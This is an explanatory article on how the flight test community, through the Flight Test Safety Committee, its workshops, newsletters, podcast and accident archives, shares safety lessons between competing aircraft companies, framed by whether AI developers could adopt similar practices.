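# How the flight test community shares safety lessons between rival organisations, and whether AI developers could do the same

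## Why flight test organisations share safety lessons

Flight test means flying a new or modified aircraft to find out how it behaves and whether it meets its requirements. Many of the companies that do it compete for the same customers, but their test pilots and engineers still tell one another about accidents, near misses and risky test methods. They do this mostly through volunteer bodies that they are not legally required to join. Companies that build advanced AI also compete with one another and test systems that can fail in unexpected ways. Whether the flight test arrangements would suit AI companies depends on how the sharing works and whether it prevents accidents.

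### Who tests aircraft, and why the dangers repeat

A flight test organisation takes an aircraft from early ground tests to certification (the regulator's approval of the design) and often tests later modifications. Test pilots fly the aircraft. Flight test engineers plan the tests and monitor the measurements, on board or in a control room that receives live data by radio. They work with mechanics, instrumentation specialists, rescue crews and the pilots of chase aircraft, who fly alongside and watch for problems. *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017), written for manufacturers by the volunteer Flight Test Safety Committee, recommends that an engineer and a test pilot write each test plan together. For riskier tests, it recommends that a board of senior people then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

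Much of this work is similar across companies because the rules are similar. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and under its regulations every applicant flies many of the same manoeuvres. One of them is used to find the lowest speed at which a pilot can keep the aircraft straight on the runway after an engine fails. NASA's *Minimum Control Speed*, an entry in a database of test hazards that the agency hosted, covers this test for large aeroplanes. The danger it lists is running off the runway, and it gives four causes: a burst tyre or collapsed landing gear, uneven thrust, a failed flight control, and a minimum speed higher than the engineers predicted. NASA's entry for small aeroplanes lists the same danger and causes, and it refers testers to the large-aeroplane guidance because the small-aeroplane guidance has little on the subject.

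Different companies also face the same physical hazards. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and that angle is typically shallower close to the ground than at altitude. NASA's *Takeoff Speeds*, another database entry, warns that stall measurements taken at altitude can therefore mislead crews on the runway. Any company with a new jet can encounter this problem, even with an experienced crew. When NASA announced the database in 2007, FAA test pilot Rod Huete pointed out that accidents had happened to the most experienced crews as well as to novices.

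### The test hazard analysis

Before a risky test, the team writes a test hazard analysis, often a single page for each hazard. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), the order that governs certification test flights, defines the terms. The agency first issued the order in the late 1990s after a fatal 1996 accident involving one of its flight testers, as an FAA speaker recalled in *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*.

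One example is the test for minimum unstick speed, the slowest speed at which an aircraft can safely leave the runway and continue its takeoff. The pilot holds the control column fully back from early in the takeoff roll, so the nose rises as early as possible and the aircraft lifts off close to a stall. The table below shows the FAA's terms beside NASA's *Takeoff Speeds* entry for this test.

| Term | Meaning | Minimum unstick speed test |
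|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or event that could lead to harm | The aircraft leaves the runway or hits the ground |
| Cause | Whatever brings the hazard about | The pilot raises the nose too far at low speed and the wing stalls; or an engine fails when thrust is already low |
| Effect | The result if the hazard occurs | Loss of the aircraft and crew |
| Mitigation | A step that makes the hazard less likely or its effect less severe | Start at high thrust and work down; fit a tail bumper; carry only essential crew; fly in winds of 5 knots or less; keep rescue crews at least 400 feet from the runway centreline |

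NASA's entry lists 17 mitigations but has no field for the effect, so the table uses the effect from the FAA's sample sheet for another low-speed test, which lists the same cause, a stall at low altitude. Some mitigations, such as working down from high thrust, make a stall less likely, while others, such as helmets and rescue crews, only improve the crew's chances after one.

Some of the entry is practical knowledge that an outsider would be unlikely to work out from theory. For the low-thrust runs, for example, the crew marks the reduced setting by sticking masking tape across the throttle quadrant, because tape tears easily if the pilot has to pull the throttles back and abandon the takeoff. Other parts are left blank because each team has to supply the figures for its own aircraft, such as the limit on nose angle, which is given as "xx degrees".

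The team also rates the risk by how likely the hazard is and how bad its effect would be. On the FAA's sample sheet, a catastrophic effect is high risk if its probability is "occasional" and low risk if it is "improbable". Approval depends on the rating before mitigation, so a team cannot avoid scrutiny by promising to take precautions. The project's own pilot or engineer can approve a low-risk plan. A medium-risk plan needs approval from a safety officer or a tester who did not help to write it, and a high-risk plan needs approval from a manager. In the FAA's examples, minimum unstick tests are high risk at low thrust and medium risk at high thrust.

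A page this short leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. *Simplifying the Test Hazard Analysis*, a 2025 talk by Taylor Oxford, described how a Honda research team working on an electric aircraft handles that. The team first brainstorms with the people who designed the system. It searches old analyses and accident reports only afterwards, then writes a paragraph justifying each rating in a longer worksheet. Oxford advised against pasting in an earlier analysis, comparing this to playing Super Mario Bros. 3 from memory when the level starts in a different place. The FAA order has a similar warning about past plans. So an analysis from another company is useful mainly as a check on a team's own thinking, and a team that copies it whole may be worse off than one that never saw it.

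### Findings, analyses and practices

"Lessons learned" covers several sorts of material, and they differ in how easily they travel.

Accident findings explain what went wrong in a real event. In the United States they come mainly from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency separate from the FAA that investigates accidents and issues recommendations it cannot enforce. The FAA also collects reports of lesser events from its test crews, including anything unexpected that could have become unsafe. These findings are persuasive because the harm or near miss actually happened. They are also the most awkward to release, since they describe somebody's mistake or flawed aircraft.

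Teams write hazard analyses whether or not anything goes wrong, so there are far more of them. They record what a team worried about but give little sign of how justified the worry was. The *Takeoff Speeds* entry on stalls near the ground gives several paragraphs of careful advice but mentions no accident or company, so an engineer cannot tell whether the advice came from a calculation or from a crash. NASA deliberately left out references to specific events, and announced at the start that the database would do so.

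Working practices cover how a test is run, such as who may call a halt and in what words, how long crews may work, and when to stop and compare results with predictions. In *FTSW Chair Update 2026*, Stuart Rogerson, who chairs the Flight Test Safety Committee, told that year's safety workshop that the committee had just posted a list of standard radio calls from a council of manufacturers. Such a list reveals almost nothing about anyone's aircraft, so it should be the easiest material to release, but it is also hard to show that it prevented any particular accident.

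### What keeps companies quiet

A company that wants to pass on a lesson may need two clearances. De-identification removes the details that show which person, company or aircraft a report came from, which protects people from blame. Proprietary release is the company's permission, usually from its lawyers, to share internal information, and it protects designs and data that a rival could use. Both may be needed because removing names can leave in technical details, such as the angle at which a new wing stalls, and a report can embarrass its author even if it contains no secrets.

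The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Mission Statement* commits it to de-identifying all the data it collects and distributes. Under the FAA order, the agency strips identities from event reports and keeps proprietary data in-house. But in a small profession, people can still recognise an event after the names are removed. When Oxford joked about cushioning a landing with a pile of mattresses and alluded to the crew of a Harrier jump jet, the audience already knew the story. The details that identify an aircraft, such as its wing shape or stall protection, are also often the ones another team needs.

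Sharing safety lessons could expose trade secrets, but Bart Henwood, who managed the database project for NASA, said in the 2007 announcement that such an effort puts accident prevention above any one organisation's competitive edge. He said the project had been long delayed because no organisation had committed the time and resources. Huete added that companies had built good safety databases but kept them in-house.

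Reputation matters at least as much. In *Welcome & FTSC Update/Chairman Comments*, Rogerson warned that workshop talks "could reflect negatively on an overall program" and asked the audience to protect the presenters. Terry Pierce opened the 2025 workshop by asking people not to record the talks or treat them as corporate releases (*FTSW Greensboro Welcome Chairman Comments*, 2025). Oxford's concern extended beyond aviation because the public knows Honda for its cars, and news of a test crash could hurt the whole company.

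Liability gives lawyers a further reason to refuse, because a document showing that a company knew of a hazard before a crash would help anyone who sues the company afterwards. Investigations also add delay, since companies that take part in an NTSB inquiry generally may not release what they learn from it until the agency releases it or gives permission. After a Gulfstream G650 crashed during a test in April 2011, the NTSB did not publish its report until 2012.

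### What gets them talking

The people who fly tests have the most to gain from hearing about earlier ones, and many of them know each other. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP) exists partly to help its members exchange flight test methods. It reports that it has more than 2,400 members in 30 countries and that its headquarters is named after Harry Brackett, the first member to die in the work. The Society of Flight Test Engineers (SFTE) is its counterpart for engineers. Its *About* page traces it to a group of young engineers on Boeing's 737 programme who in 1968 wanted better communication across the industry. Members of both societies and of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a much broader professional society for aerospace, formed the Flight Test Safety Committee in November 1994, according to the committee's *About FTSC* page. By 2025 the committee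 had no AIAA liaison.

Lessons also spread when people change jobs, because they bring habits and warnings to their new company without having to file a report. Oxford worked at Cessna and then Gulfstream before Honda, and SFTE makes it easy for members to switch local chapters when they change employers. When the hazard database was offline in 2025, Rogerson advised the workshop to talk to the people in the room, which he said the community had always done. This is fast and probably effective among friends, but it does little for a new company whose staff have no such friends, and it leaves no record for researchers to count.

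Prototypes are also expensive. Oxford told the start-ups in the audience that losing one vehicle could mean losing the company, either through the repair bill or because investors took their money elsewhere. That risk gives firms a strong motive to learn from other firms' accidents, but an equally strong motive to say little about their own.

### From a lesson to fewer accidents

For sharing to prevent an accident, five things have to happen in order:

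1. Someone submits a lesson, in writing or in a talk.
2. The employer clears it for release, with identifying details removed where necessary.
3. Someone who needs it, usually a team planning a similar test, finds it.
4. That team acts on it by changing its plan, its aircraft or its procedures.
5. Fewer accidents of that kind follow.

A scheme can do well at several of these steps and still achieve nothing. If each of the first four steps worked half the time, independently of the others, only one lesson in sixteen would change a test. Failure can also occur at any step. Rogerson told the 2026 workshop that the hazard database had gone years without a new analysis, which is a failure at submission even if the old entries were good.

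There is less evidence for the later items on the list. Organisers can count papers and a website can log searches, but outsiders rarely see a company act on a lesson. The committee's 2017 guidance makes research into past lessons a "non-negotiable" part of planning, and Rogerson urged attendees to write what they heard into their own procedures, but neither is evidence that anyone did so.

The last step is the hardest to establish because test accidents are few, the aircraft differ, and better simulators or instruments could lower the accident rate without any sharing. Huete said in 2007 that a widely available database could have prevented many flight test accidents, but NASA's announcement gives no examples. A specific case would be more convincing, such as a crew that recovered from a hazard because of what it had read about it. A crash whose cause another company had already written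 up would be just as informative, because investigators could try to find out at which step the warning failed to get through.

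## The Flight Test Safety Committee and its annual workshop

Before the Flight Test Safety Committee existed, test pilots could present safety papers at the annual symposium of SETP, the test pilots' society. In the early 1990s a few members came to think safety got too little attention there. One of them was Rod Huete, then chief of safety at Edwards Air Force Base in California and later the FAA's lead on the hazard database. In the committee's *A Historical Case Study of Why the FTSC Exists*, a talk from about 2023, he recalled that a colleague proposed a separate committee and the society's board approved it. The committee was formed in November 1994. SFTE, the engineers' society, ran a safety workshop in 1995 but did not intend to continue, so the new committee took over and held its first workshop in Lancaster, California, in 1996.

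Huete used a crash to explain the committee's purpose. He and John Nance, an aviation consultant, had made a training video at Edwards about crew resource management, which teaches a crew to pool what they know and to speak up. They extended the training to the engineers in the control room. In the video's fictional scenario, a propulsion engineer notices an unsteady pressure reading, hesitates to tell the test director, and stays silent until the engine fails. Huete and Nance presented the idea at the 1993 symposium.

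On 19 January 1995 NASA lost an X-31 research aircraft in much the same way. The new airspeed probe had no working heater, but the pilot did not know this and switched it on in damp, freezing air. People in the control room knew, and discussed it with their headsets pulled aside. They took more than two minutes to tell him, and then said only that the heater might not be hooked up. The flight computers were receiving false airspeed readings, and the aircraft soon went out of control and the pilot ejected.

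Huete argued that the team could have prevented the crash by adopting the training. The resemblance is close, but he picked the case in hindsight and had helped to make the video. The case is also weak support for sharing between organisations, because the X-31 was flying from Edwards, where the Air Force had made the video, and the team still did not act on the lesson. An audience member pointed out that most organisations now teach crew resource management every year and still have accidents of this kind. Huete blamed slide lectures, and said the training works only if pilots and control room engineers practise together in a simulator. Another listener, from NASA, said the agency had been replaying the X-31 film to train control room teams for its new X-59. NASA therefore did act on the lesson, but almost thirty years after losing the aircraft itself.

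### Volunteers, employers and money

Under the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Charter* (2021), the committee has no general membership. It consists of its directors, who must belong to SETP or SFTE, serve five-year terms and normally work unpaid. In the committee's *FTSW Chair Update* of May 2026, Rogerson, the current chairman, gave the maximum as 12 directors. The board had raised the limit from 12 to 15 in 2015, and the 2021 charter allows 15, so he was quoting either the old limit or a newer charter.

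The directors' employers include direct competitors. The Flight Test Safety Committee's undated *Board of Directors* web page lists people from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and several smaller firms, and Rogerson announced new directors from Cirrus and Turkish Aerospace in 2026. The FAA, NASA and SFTE each have a liaison. Some of these people run test safety in their day jobs. According to biographies published by the committee, Rogerson is responsible for the board that reviews the safety of all Textron Aviation's engineering test flights, and Addison Tower, the FAA liaison, manages the safety system for 65 of the agency's flight testers. People in such jobs can turn a lesson from a committee call into a procedure at work.

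Rogerson told the 2026 workshop that the committee's exclusive concern with safety distinguishes it from its parent societies, and that it works mainly through data sharing and education. Four subcommittees, which anyone can join, do much of the work:

- One organises the workshops.
- One brings test pilot schools together regularly to compare the risks of teaching students to test aircraft.
- One looks after SAFETY NET, the search tool that replaced the hazard database.
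- One is writing an audit checklist for safety management systems (an organisation's policies and checks for finding and reducing risk), and has paused until the FAA finishes revising its order on test risk.

Under its charter, the committee is meant to fund itself, but SETP's charitable foundation keeps financial control of the workshops, and SETP staff handle the accounts and secretarial work. Rogerson said that the committee's only income is the small surplus from workshops, and that sponsorship keeps the registration fee down. A volunteer built the first version of the search tool, but he is now paid as a contractor to maintain it because Rogerson thought the job had grown too big for a volunteer. A poorly attended workshop would therefore leave less money for the online archive. The arrangement costs little, but it leaves the committee dependent on what companies choose to contribute.

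### From call for papers to video

Each workshop starts with a call for papers, and the workshop subcommittee selects the talks from the submissions. It has plenty to choose from. The Flight Test Safety Committee (2025) received 19 papers for the single day of talks at Greensboro, North Carolina, and fitted one talk into the lunch break. Rogerson said the 2026 selection was hard too.

The 2026 workshop took place on 5 and 6 May at a hotel in Fort Worth, Texas. Eric Kinney of the FAA spent the first morning teaching crew resource management for flight test. In the second half, recorded in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Tutorial Flight Test Crew Resource Management Part 2*, he invited stories about safety-significant events, about events that almost happened, and about outside pressure on test crews. That afternoon Bell, the helicopter manufacturer, let attendees tour its Flight Research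 Center. The second day had ten half-hour talks, with a panel discussion after each of the two sessions. This is the line-up from the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Workshop Presentation Program* (2026):

| Speakers | Organisation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Joslin | Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University | A scale for rating how pilots' interventions contribute to safety |
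| Christopher Caps, Dulnath Wijayratne | Boeing | A cockpit display designed for test flights |
| Tarik Turkmen, Markus Scherdel | Dornier Seawings | Finding the conditions in which a seaplane porpoises (pitches up and down on the water) |
| Ahmet Yilmaz, Dinçer Doğukan Göle | Turkish Aerospace | Test pilots' lessons from long-endurance and jet combat drones |
| Kevin Switick | AVIAN, Sapphire Solutions | Preventing mishaps caused by pressure from programme managers |
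| Amit Alfia | ITPS Canada, a test pilot school | Integrating people from different cultures safely |
| Martin Smith | Presage Group | Noticing threats that are easy to miss |
| Lütfi Suat Cihan | Turkish Aerospace | Introducing a safety management system |
| Steve Wicklund | Boeing | A safety action group in Boeing's test organisation |
| Keith Gittemeier, Terry Lutz, Dave Lewandowski | Manufacturers Flight Test Council | How manufacturers work together on test safety |

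SFTE reported that the Boeing display talk was the workshop's best presentation. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Custom Flight Test Display*, Caps explained that test data used to appear on add-on screens, with a layout that varied by manoeuvre and a position that varied by aircraft. Pilots had to remember targets and limits, and the second pilot sometimes read the g-forces aloud. The new display, VERA, puts these figures beside the normal flight instruments. The pilot lines up a pointer with a target mark, and colours show when to recover from the manoeuvre and when to abandon the test.

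Boeing's designers visited colleagues working on the company's T-7 jet. The T-7's chief pilot directed them to an older society paper on flight test aids, written by people from the B-2 bomber programme. The published lesson reached the new team only because someone they were already talking to remembered it.

The display was also easy to disclose, since Boeing's *Flight test insights go real time* (2025) had publicised it eight months earlier. But Wijayratne's talk went beyond the publicity by describing what he called "a little bit of our secret sauce", the process by which the team breaks a manoeuvre into steps, works out what the pilot needs to know at each one, and then tries the new feature in a simulator.

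Switick's material was more awkward, so he named no companies. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Ethics*, he described his recent consulting for aviation start-ups, most of them run by chief executives from outside aviation. The refrain there was "speed is life". One company wanted him to bring in more process and discipline but asked him not to use either word. At another point in his consulting, a technician told a chief executive about a possible flaw in the design and lost the job the next day. No company would have put that story forward for release. A consultant with several clients can tell it because the audience cannot easily work out which client he means, but they cannot check the story either.

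Switick had first raised the subject at Greensboro in 2025. Someone from ITPS in the audience asked him to teach the school's future test pilots, which led to a four-hour lecture that he condensed for Fort Worth. When he asked the Fort Worth audience who had been at Greensboro, few had. That turnover helps to spread a lesson, but it makes it harder to ask people a year later whether they used it.

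Awards follow at the dinner. The Flight Test Safety Committee (2026) gives three, each with a corporate sponsor:

- The Dave Houle award, sponsored by Bombardier, is for the best talk. Under the charter the judges score its content, its delivery and their own overall impression.
- The Tony LeVier award, sponsored by Gentex, is for a recent contribution to test safety by one person or a small group. A single act that may have saved lives or an aircraft can qualify.
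- The Hugh Dryden award, sponsored by Textron Aviation, is for lifetime achievement and was new in 2025.

These awards give engineers a reason to write a paper. They do less to persuade employers to release findings. The best-talk prize can go only to someone whose company has already agreed to the talk, and the LeVier award is not open to organisations, so a company gets no prize for releasing an embarrassing finding. The judges also score talks at the workshop, before anyone has had time to use the lessons in them.

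Under its charter, the committee has a month after the workshop to post every presentation that its author can release. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *FTSW Fort Worth Presentations* (2026) has videos "approved for public release" of the tutorial, the chairman's update and ten talks. Boeing's talk on its safety action group is missing, and a talk by SFTE's president, Jeff Canclini, appears in its place. Canclini probably filled the slot on the day, since his talk has the number that Boeing's would have had in the transcripts. The missing video is not proof that Boeing withheld anything.

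Stuart Rogerson of Textron Aviation urged attendees to show the videos to colleagues who had not attended. The committee also posts transcripts so that people can search what speakers said, but software generates them and nobody corrects them. The 2026 transcripts give Rogerson's name and employer as "Stuart Archerston, Orca Tech and Aviation" and call the LeVier award the "Tony Avila" award. A keyword search for a person or an unusual aircraft part could easily miss the right talk.

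### Accidents are a small part of the programme

Judging by their titles, all ten talks at Fort Worth were about general practice rather than a specific accident or near miss. But the titles don't show everything that was discussed. The tutorial drew out attendees' own stories, and the Turkish Aerospace pilots may well have described particular events among their lessons.

The two 2025 workshops had 15 presentations each, including tutorials but not welcomes or dinner speeches. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Workshop Presentation Program* (2025) for Greensboro lists only one talk whose title refers to a specific accident, Rogerson's review of the NTSB report on a test accident involving a Cessna 208B, a single-engine turboprop. Switick's talk there had "A Tragic Tale for Our Future" in its title, but he said in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Testing Like Its 1959*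 that it was an observation about the industry, not a lesson learned. Other speakers covered hazard analysis, drone crews, helicopter-aeroplane hybrids and the choice between ways of piloting a prototype.

The European workshop in Trieste, Italy, that November included three talks on accidents, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Workshop Presentation Program* (2025). Rogerson repeated his Cessna review. Two speakers from the Politecnico di Milano, a university, described an accident to an experimental aircraft with several electric propellers. Giuseppe Segreto of Leonardo's helicopter division described an accident during his own company's development of the AW109S Trekker helicopter. Much of the rest of the program covered production flight testing, in which a manufacturer flies each newly built aircraft before delivery.

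The speakers' employers matter as much as the count. The facts of the Cessna accident were already in a public report, and a university has no aircraft sales to lose. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *2024 FTSW Program* (2024) lists a talk on a fatal accident involving an MQ-9 drone, but the speaker came from the US Air Force and was presenting an investigation board's results. Of these accident talks, only Segreto's had a manufacturer's employee describing what went wrong in the manufacturer's own development programme, which is the kind of lesson a competitor would find hardest to get elsewhere.

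Test accidents are rare, which partly explains the shortage, but near misses should be more common. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin suggested that near misses are absent because there is no formal way to record and share cases in which pilots rescued the situation. When a crew recovers, there may be no investigation or report, and so nothing to present.

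European engineers also get fewer chances to hear such talks in person. The committee lists eight European workshops between 2007 and 2015 but only two since, in London in 2022 and in Trieste. Rogerson hopes to hold another in 2028. The North American workshop is still annual, and the next is near Denver in May 2027.

### What listeners may do with a talk

The Flight Test Safety Committee sets conditions for everyone who attends a workshop or opens a talk on its website. They must do their utmost to protect the reputations of the speakers and their organisations. They must treat what they hear as background, and contact the speaker or the company before using it in a story or another presentation. They need the author's written consent to use any of it in a press release or article. The committee can bar people who break these rules, and their employers, from later workshops and from its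 online recordings.

The ban on recording came from the 2025 workshop's host, Terry Pearce of Honda Aircraft, whose name the transcript spells "Pierce". He also said that he had asked speakers for permission to use their talks in discussions at his own company, and that they usually agreed. The rules therefore mainly give speakers a say in where their lessons go after the workshop, and those lessons can still reach test teams.

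These arrangements are hard to reconcile with the committee's promise to de-identify all its data. The workshop programme gives each speaker's name and employer, and sometimes the title of the talk names the aircraft. Rogerson was more careful at Greensboro, where he said the online information should be de-identified as far as possible. To protect contributors, the committee plans to remove names from the written hazard analyses it collects. It keeps the names on talks, which lets listeners question the person who was there, and protects speakers by asking listeners to be discreet.

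The committee also promises unrestricted access to its online repository, whereas its older statement of purpose offered a database only to members and member organisations. Anyone who accepts the website's conditions can open the talks, but they cannot freely reuse them or see presentations that the author or the author's company declined to release.

The penalty works best on people inside the profession. An engineer who leaks a talk could get the whole company excluded, and would have to face the speaker at the next event. A reporter who doesn't plan to attend again has little to fear. A private agreement also might not stop a court from demanding a recording. The conditions contain no rule for regulators, although FAA staff teach tutorials, give talks and advise the committee. A speaker who describes a mistake has to assume that the agency certifying the aircraft will hear about it.

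The committee films the talks for publication, so speakers also have good reason to prepare something their lawyers would accept in public. That may be why the programme is mostly about general practice. At Greensboro, Rogerson recommended the coffee breaks and the dinner, which are not filmed, as some of the best places for discussion.

### The pilot who remembered

Companies have long been reluctant to share. Mark Hussey, an earlier chairman, complained about this to Guy Norris of Flight International. FlightGlobal hosts the article without a date, but Hussey describes mid-2000 as a turning point and names Safire and Adam Aircraft among the start-ups then seeking advice, which places it in the early 2000s. He said the hardest part was getting companies' legal offices to approve the release of proprietary information. He thought the information would get out anyway, and that anyone could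 guess who "a large American airframe manufacturer" was. Hussey was arguing for cooperation, but a company lawyer could reasonably take his point as a warning that de-identification does not work.

Requests for advice had fewer problems. Hussey said that small companies would ask whether anyone had experience of a particular test, and often get 14 or 15 replies. One company asked about an FAA rule requiring a spin parachute, which helps pull an aircraft out of a spin. People replied that no such rule existed but that the parachute was a good idea, and explained how to fit one. These exchanges start with someone who needs the lesson, so nobody has to find it later in an archive. Those who answer can also give advice without admitting to the accident that taught them the lesson. However, the figure of 14 or 15 is Hussey's recollection, and it shows only that people were willing to help. Norris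 did not report whether the company fitted the parachute.

Norris's article also has the best story in the committee's favour. A few weeks after attending a workshop, an Australian test pilot got into a potentially fatal pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's movements and make the swings larger. Norris wrote that the pilot escaped by recalling a lesson from the workshop that "flashed through his mind".

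If the story is accurate, a lesson from a talk helped a pilot avoid an accident. Such evidence is rare, and it shows that a talk can help where a database cannot, since a pilot in an oscillation has no time to look anything up. But the article does not identify the pilot, the aircraft, the speaker or the lesson, so nobody can compare the advice with what he did. He might have recovered anyway, because test pilots train for pilot-induced oscillation, a well-known hazard. He had also heard the talk only weeks before, so the story is little guide to what he would have remembered after five years.

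There is also a selection problem, because the committee is more likely to hear from a pilot who remembered a talk and survived than from one who heard the same talk and forgot it, and it has every reason to repeat the survivor's story. With enough people attending every year (153 had signed up for the workshop where Huete spoke), a few such stories would probably turn up even if the talks rarely made a difference. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that a workshop can prevent an accident, but almost no evidence of how often this happens. To estimate that, the committee would need to ask attendees some months later what they had changed, and count those who had changed nothing.

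## Papers, accident files and newsletters of the test pilot and engineer societies

People who miss a talk need a record of it. The safety workshop produces no proceedings and its speakers do not have to write a paper, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 26-01* (2026). Written papers come instead from the symposia that SETP and SFTE each hold in the autumn.

The societies also hold regional meetings. SETP worked with local branches of SFTE, the AIAA and the Vertical Flight Society on its *Southwest Aerospace Symposium* (2026), a one-day event at the University of Texas at Arlington. Three talks on the programme had "lessons learned" in their titles, including one from Virgin Galactic on its VSS Unity spaceplane and one from Bombardier on testing at high-altitude airports. Student teams also had slots that day, so some students could hear these lessons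 before their first job.

The papers and recordings are less openly available. At SETP's 2018 symposium Douglas Wickert, a US Air Force colonel, proposed a new way of thinking about risk in flight test, and SETP put the video on its website for members only. Wickert agreed to share his slides and paper more widely through the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter, which began with *Flight Test Safety Fact 19-01* (2019). David Kern, an FAA test pilot in Atlanta, then scheduled the video as mandatory training for his team. This is unusually good evidence that a lesson reached people who fly tests, although the newsletter did not report whether they changed anything afterwards.

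Wickert also told the newsletter's editor, Mark Jones Jr., that he had never heard of the Flight Test Safety Committee, although he had just written more than thirty pages on flight test risk and the committee was 24 years old. Jones has since used the newsletter to share material with people who might otherwise miss it. Its March 2025 issue, for example, reprinted an article from SETP's magazine, *Cockpit*.

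### Dave Houle's accident files

Dave Houle, a founding member of the Flight Test Safety Committee, collected papers on accidents for use at work. When his company was planning a test campaign, he would drop a tall stack of folders on a colleague's desk and suggest reading about a particular accident before the flights. Pete Donath told this story in the committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 20-09* (2020), which announced that the committee had put the collection online after Houle's death. Donath edited it into eight scanned volumes of almost 3,000 pages, covering 1929 to 2011. They include press cuttings, handwritten notes and full investigation reports, and anyone can download them.

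Houle knew which test was coming and which accident resembled it. A reader of the scanned folders has to find the relevant accident without him, starting from the Flight Test Safety Committee's *F.T. Accidents File 1 Index*, which covers all eight volumes despite its name. Each row covers one document and gives its volume and page, the type of aircraft and engine, a short comment, the manoeuvre, the cause, the date, and the numbers of people aboard, killed and injured. The location column is nearly always blank.

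One row points to page 2 of volume 6, for an accident to a Britten-Norman Islander on 27 June 1990, with the comment "CTO in Gusty Winds" and the cause "Atmos/Perf". That page of the Flight Test Safety Committee's *F.T. Accidents 6* is a British accident bulletin based on the pilot's own report. He was at Bembridge on the Isle of Wight, showing that the aircraft would stay within 9.1 metres of its intended path if an engine failed during takeoff. He imitated a failure by shutting off the fuel. The engine took a few seconds to run down, so he had to judge the moment in advance, aiming for 60 knots, give or take 5.

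This worked with the left engine, which ran down at 63 knots, and the aircraft drifted 3 metres. The right engine ran down at about 70 knots, just after a gust had lifted the aircraft off the runway. When the aircraft was 35 to 40 feet up and well to the right, the pilot thought he had too little room left to stop, so he kept going. The airspeed fell, perhaps because the gust had died, and the aircraft sank to the ground beyond the runway despite full power. Neither crew member was hurt.

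The bulletin contains no recommendations, so readers have to work out the lesson themselves. An engineer planning the same test might set a lower wind limit, or look for a way to cut the engine with less delay. But that engineer could easily miss the page, because the row does not contain the word "engine", uses "CTO" for what is presumably "continued takeoff", and wrongly lists the aircraft's turbines as piston engines.

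Other rows have the wrong date. The index puts the crash of an Antonov An-74 in June 1991, but the document in the file is dated 16 September. A web page in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *F.T. Accidents 5* dates the crash of a cargo aircraft called the Pregnant Guppy to 12.05.1970, but the index has 5 December, so one of the two probably has the day and month reversed. The committee describes the index as rudimentary.

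Houle's other guide to the files, the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Aircraft Accidents and Significant Incidents*, is an 80-page table that summarises each event and is better for spotting patterns. Three rows describe accidents to McDonnell Douglas MD600N helicopters at Flagstaff, Arizona, within eleven weeks in 1996 and 1997. In each case the pilot was simulating an engine failure to find the heights and speeds from which the helicopter could still land safely. In the row for the third accident, Houle noted that the company had apparently not finished studying the earlier ones, and that the pilot and test engineer had not received information about a previous accident.

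Crews testing Bell, Enstrom and Robinson helicopters had made four hard landings in the same kind of test since December 1991, so the hazard was well known in the industry. Even so, a warning from inside one crew's own company did not reach them. A better archive would have fixed that only if someone had put the right page on the crew's desk, as Houle used to.

The table's first row, on the Gulfstream G650 crash, still lists the cause as "TBD" because nobody updated it after the NTSB's report.

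### Reaching people who stay at home

Jones's newsletter, *Flight Test Safety Fact*, began in January 2019 and was meant to reach every member of both societies and everyone who had attended a workshop in the previous two years. It was sent by email, but at the end of 2019 Jones reported that almost 200 members had not given their society an email address.

A typical issue combines an essay with notices about meetings and awards. The January 2026 essay was about John Aaron, a NASA engineer who looked into an odd instrument reading from a ground test. When lightning struck Apollo 12 after launch, he remembered the reading and suggested the switch setting that restored the spacecraft's data. Other issues carry readers' letters or describe methods a team has tried, such as a checklist for judging whether the control room crew is fit for the day's test.

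Art Tomassetti, a former chairman of the Flight Test Safety Committee, hosts its monthly podcast, which started in January 2020 and is now called *On Condition*. By mid-2026 the committee had recorded 69,600 downloads over 78 episodes, or about 890 per episode. The average was almost the same in 2025, with 61,000 downloads over 69 episodes. Either average is well under half of SETP's membership alone, so a typical episode probably reaches a minority of the profession, though far more people than a workshop does. Downloads are also an imprecise count of listeners, since some people download an episode twice and others never play it.

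The newsletter's readership is harder to gauge. When Rogerson asked for a show of hands at the 2026 workshop, most of the audience knew the podcast and fewer knew the newsletter. Awareness is probably lower among people less keen to travel to a safety meeting. Jones wrote in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *New Podcast Episode* that one company's test safety manager had used a topic from a past issue in his regular safety meeting.

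### Counting the accidents

The first newsletter's headline was "24 Dead in 15 Accidents since 2011". Jones warned that the numbers depended on who was counting and what they classed as flight test. A public copy of the accident data is on the newsletter's account on GitHub, a website for sharing and jointly editing files, and Jones proposed that flight testers add to it.

In early 2024 a reader, Hunter Bloch, took up the idea in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 24-03* (2024). He listed four accidents missing from the Houle archive, including crashes of electric aircraft made by Joby Aviation and Vertical Aerospace. He wanted each entry to include talks by the people involved as well as the official report. He also expected problems with foreign-language reports and with search terms, since most people would search for a particular kind of test.

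Bloch set out his options a year later, in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 25-03* (2025). Flight testers could share an online spreadsheet, build a database on GitHub or elsewhere, or help the Flight Safety Foundation label the test accidents in its worldwide database. The last option looks the most practical, because the foundation already gathers the reports and volunteers would only have to label the ones that involve test flights. Bloch pointed out that national databases are public but seldom let users filter for test flights, and that Houle's list was mostly American.

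Rogerson supported the request for submissions, but his own plan, which went ahead, was to use a language model to search the committee's material. His priorities for the coming year, listed in May 2026, did not include an accident list. On its web page, *Dave Houle Flight Test Accident Archive*, the Flight Test Safety Committee still offers the eight volumes ending in 2011 and asks people to email anything similar. The proposal has produced some useful letters and a short list of accidents missing from the archive, but no up-to-date public count.

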